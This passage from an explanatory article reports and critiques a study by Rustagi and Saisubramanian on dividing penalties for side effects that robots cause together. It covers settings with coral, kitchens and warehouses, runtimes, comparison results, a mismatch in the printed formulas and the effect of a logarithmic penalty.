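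The simulations covered three settings, with five layouts of each. In the first, underwater robots carrying chemical samples could damage coral if several gathered near it. In the second, kitchen robots had to keep food away from rubbish bins. The third was the warehouse with its narrow corridors. Rustagi and Saisubramanian varied the number of robots and timed the method with up to 100. At that number, the basic version took 4 minutes for the coral, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen.

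In all three settings, the divided penalty reduced side effects more than the alternatives, which included a penalty on each robot's own effect. Only half of the robots had to change their plans in these comparisons. Some harm could remain because the robots still put their tasks first. In the physical test with two robots, a method that mixed each robot's own reward with concern for the others raised the share of harmful states from 40.3% to 46.8%. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the increase to the smaller penalties, which made each robot less cautious.

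These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of dividing the penalty. As printed, the formula for a robot's own effect subtracts the highest penalty among its neighbours, while the formula for the divided penalty subtracts the lowest. This mismatch could cause part of the difference in results.

The simulated harm also has no sharp threshold. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so each extra robot adds less than the one before. In the simplest version, ln(N + 1), eleven robots in a corridor cause a joint penalty of 2.48, and removing one lowers it by 0.09. The eleven individual effects add up to only 39% of the joint penalty, but each is above zero, so a penalty on individual effects gives every robot some reason to stay out of the corridor. The same kind of penalty would give a copy no reason to avoid withdrawing from a bank with 700,000 withdrawals.
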